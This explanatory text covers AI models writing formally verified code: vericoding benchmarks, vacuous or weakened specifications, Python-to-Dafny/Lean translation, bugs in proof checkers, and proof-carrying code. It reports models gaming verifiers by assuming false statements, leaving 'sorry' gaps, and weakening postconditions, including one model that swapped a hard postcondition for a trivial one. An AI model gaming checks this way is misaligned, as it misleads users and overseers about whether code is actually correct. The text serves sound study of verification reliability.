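In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They call this *vericoding*, as opposed to "vibe coding" from plain-language requests. Besides Dafny, the benchmark uses Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and Lean, a programming language and theorem prover in which proofs are built step by step. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the error messages from its previous attempt. It could change both the program and the proof.

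The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and 10,868 of them passed the quality checks. The table leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications; the researchers report those results separately.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

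The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

Part of the difference between languages comes from what a proof has to cover. Dafny's integers have no size limit, but a Verus proof must also show that fixed-size integers do not overflow. For `total` with a 64-bit result and caps of up to 4,294,967,295, limiting the list to two billion amounts would be enough to rule out overflow. Translation errors also made some Verus tasks different from the originals. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoids this by using matching specifications in all three languages, and it still found Dafny the easiest for models.

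Adding proofs to finished programs is easier. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that lack the hints Dafny needs, the best success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

In everyday use, nobody gives the model a formal specification. *VeriContest* (2026) tests the writing of specifications, code and proofs separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code from a plain-language description for 97.51% of the problems, but correct specifications for only 57.16% and proofs for only 13.82%. It produced all three together for 6.76%.

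Agents that work for longer can prove properties of much larger programs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for data of less than one gigabyte. The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof, not from the compression method. This is a single success that Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, chose to report, so it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

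### Verified programs that prove too little

A model can satisfy a verifier without proving its code correct. It can make the verifier assume something false, leave a gap in the proof with Lean's `sorry` command, or weaken the postcondition to `true`. Bursuc and colleagues blocked the first two methods by searching for them, and the third by not letting models edit the specification.

The researchers inspected five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The proofs in these cases were valid but covered easier or different problems, so the success rates above include some programs that would not meet the original description.

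When models also write the specifications, the gap can be far larger. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing system in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted almost every program, but few of the accepted programs had any postcondition:

| Benchmark | Programs | Dafny accepts | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses the separate specification |
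|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

If a program has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that the code is well formed and terminates, but it proves nothing about the answer. The system's prompt shows the model an example with no postcondition, followed by tests written as `expect` statements, so the model was not cheating when it left the postcondition out. During verification, Dafny assumes that `expect` statements hold, and it checks them only when the program runs.

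The last column needs more careful reading than the one before it. It counts programs whose postcondition names a function or condition defined in a separate specification file, so it would miss a useful postcondition written directly into the program and would count a named condition even if it is always true.

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the named condition requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

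The team's own system, VCG, requires every postcondition to refer to the specification. Yet 11.5% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% failed on problems from VeriContest. Faulty specifications are the most likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also cause these failures.

VeriContest checks for weak specifications by turning the postcondition into a program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. A postcondition that accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7 fails the check. The same check would expose the misread specification of `total` if someone supplied a correct total for a list with a large refund.

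Models may also weaken a specification because the proof is hard. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into WhyML, the input language of the verification tool Why3, and add specifications. When the model could not prove a complex postcondition, it used the simplest one available instead. Ten functions are too few to show how often this happens, but the incentive exists wherever the same model writes both the specification and the proof.

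### Proofs about translated Python

Dafny, Lean and Why3 do not check Python code directly, so a tool has to translate the program first, and the proof is about the translation. In Danial and Khan's study, a function that adds up a list took all ten permitted attempts. In the last one, the model replaced the original loop with a recursive function. Why3 proved that function correct, but the proof applies to the Python loop only if the two always give the same result.

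VeriPy, the tool that compared two versions of a Django function, leaves the Python code unchanged. The developer adds the specification and invariants as comments, and VeriPy translates the code into Dafny or Lean by fixed rules. Lwin reports proofs in both languages for 25 pieces of code from seven projects. The two languages can require very different amounts of work. For a 37-line function that reads times, Dafny needed no supporting definitions or lemmas, while Lean needed 976 lines of them.

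Nobody has proved that VeriPy's translation always preserves the meaning of the Python program. Checking the program in both Dafny and Lean helps guard against errors in one translation, but the two translations share some of VeriPy's code, and a mistake there could affect both proofs.

The translation also makes assumptions about the inputs. For instance, Python lets a programmer define a new kind of integer with its own rules for addition. A proof that `total` is correct for ordinary integers would not apply to a list of these. VeriPy can therefore generate *run-time guards*, which check the types and preconditions on every call to the function. The guards can slow the code down. One step of a code formatter took about 3.2 microseconds without them and 69.5 with them.

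VeriPy generates a guard from the code and its specification whether or not the proof succeeded, so the presence of a guard is not evidence that a proof exists. The guard may detect a bad input, or an output that violates a postcondition it can check, but only during the run in which the error occurs.

More seriously, an audit of VeriPy found that a supporting file for a Lean proof could add a false statement as a hypothesis. Lean then correctly checked a theorem of the form "if this false statement holds, the program meets its specification", and VeriPy reported that the program met its specification. Lwin has since blocked such hypotheses. A tool that reports a proof has to confirm both that the checker accepted the theorem and that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

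VeriPy's study also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the benchmarks above. The model had up to three responses to update small functions and prove that they met fixed specifications. It succeeded in 10 of 24 trials without the proof of the old version and in 14 with it. The difference came from one library, whose old proof showed how to use certain definitions. When a follow-up gave both groups this information, the difference disappeared.

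### Defects in the trusted base

When a program with a valid proof fails, either the specification was wrong or something the proof didn't cover failed. Testers have found defects, some more closely connected to the proof than others.

Bugs can remain in the parts of a program that a proof doesn't cover. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes recalls that tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps.

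Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have more of these boundaries between verified and unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The proofs relied on assumptions about the code surrounding the verified parts, and the bugs violated those assumptions, mostly where verified and unverified code met.

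The Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, provides a more recent case. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so as not to reveal that the code had proofs, and had a Claude agent attack what remained. The agent used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. After 105 million runs, it had found two defects:

- lean-zip's archive reader trusts the size stated in a file. A tiny file that claims to contain an enormous amount of data makes the program run out of memory. The archive reader had no theorems at all.
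- Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, could reserve too little memory because a size calculation overflowed. The program would then write past the end of the reserved area. This code is written in C++, and Lean's proofs assume that it works. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the repair.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is a good result for Lean, but the theorem about compression accounts for only part of it. Lean's ordinary language rules already prevent most memory errors, and the theorem is not about memory. The theorem also does not guarantee that the compressed data is smaller. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same.

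The proof checker is the most important part of the trusted base. De Moura recommends a small *kernel*, a few thousand lines of code that check every step of a proof and that people can audit in full. In July 2026, five months after he wrote this, Lean's developers fixed two bugs. Either one let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, so an attacker could use it to "prove" any program correct.

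Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The second bug was worse because it also worked against comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the bug became known when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a formal report.

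De Moura also recommends separate checkers by different authors. These would have helped, since a checker called nanoda did not have the second bug. However, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar built a single proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers reduce the risk, but an attacker who knows a flaw in each can still get past both.

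Lean can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a defect in a basic function for cutting up text.

A model proving that a sorting program works is unlikely to find such flaws by accident. But a system that generates thousands of proofs and rewards whatever the checker accepts could find them, just as the search for fast GPU kernels found gaps in its tests.

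### Proof-carrying code

A receiver who checks a program's proof does not have to trust its generator. George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule chosen by the receiver, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. As with the certificates for sorting, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

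Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply the idea to code that a language model writes on request:

1. The user picks safety rules from a list, such as "no file path leads out of the permitted folder". Nobody has to write a specification for each task.
2. The system adds matching preconditions to every function that can do harm, such as those that open or write files. The generated code must use these functions for anything that affects the outside world.
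3. The model writes a Dafny program together with whatever the proof requires.
4. Dafny checks that every call satisfies its precondition. If a check fails, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to five times.

The team tried this on one task, attaching a file name to a fixed folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python answer accepted names that lead out of the folder. Its Dafny answer passed on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

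It passed because GPT-4 gave the new function its own preconditions, which rule out dangerous names. The calling program must therefore check the name. Dafny enforces the preconditions if the caller is also verified Dafny code, but an unverified caller could still pass in a dangerous name unless there is a run-time check.

A receiver no longer has to trust the model or the company that runs it, but still has to trust Dafny and its solver, the functions that access the file system, and the preconditions, which Kamran and colleagues wrote by hand. Dafny is also a much larger program than Lean's kernel, so there is more to trust.

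A rule against writing files would stop the example function's file-writing variant before it ran, but the other three variants would pass, as they did with a monitor. General safety rules can be reused for any program because they don't specify what a particular program is for.

### A specification that the user can read

Someone has to state what the program should do, but the person who knows often can't read a formal specification. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a specification language that reads almost like English but has an exact meaning. The user confirms that the specification matches the request, and a verifier then checks the generated program against it.

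Their system, Astrogator, works for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. This makes the problem easier because a specification can use ready-made concepts such as installing a package or locking a user's password. The errors it has to find can be subtle. In one task, a program had to change one setting in a settings file. Some generated programs searched for lines beginning with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could overwrite a different setting called `keys`.

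On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. It therefore failed to verify about one in six correct programs, which the user would have to check another way.

Councilman and colleagues also distinguish the set *U* of programs that the user would accept from the set ⟦*s*⟧ of programs that satisfy the specification *s*. The verifier can test whether a program is in ⟦*s*⟧, but only the user knows *U*. The researchers expect ⟦*s*⟧ to contain all of *U* and some other programs, because people leave out details. For example, a request to "create a file" at a certain location does not specify who should own the file or what it should contain.

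A misread request is worse than an incomplete one. If the specification of `total` limits payments only, no program in ⟦*s*⟧ is also in *U*, so the verifier rejects every version the user would accept. A readable specification gives the user a chance to notice this before accepting any code. A user who wanted refunds limited too would probably object to "Count each payment as at most the cap and each refund in full." They would not object to "Limit each amount to the cap", even if its formal meaning left refunds alone, because it is almost exactly what they asked for.
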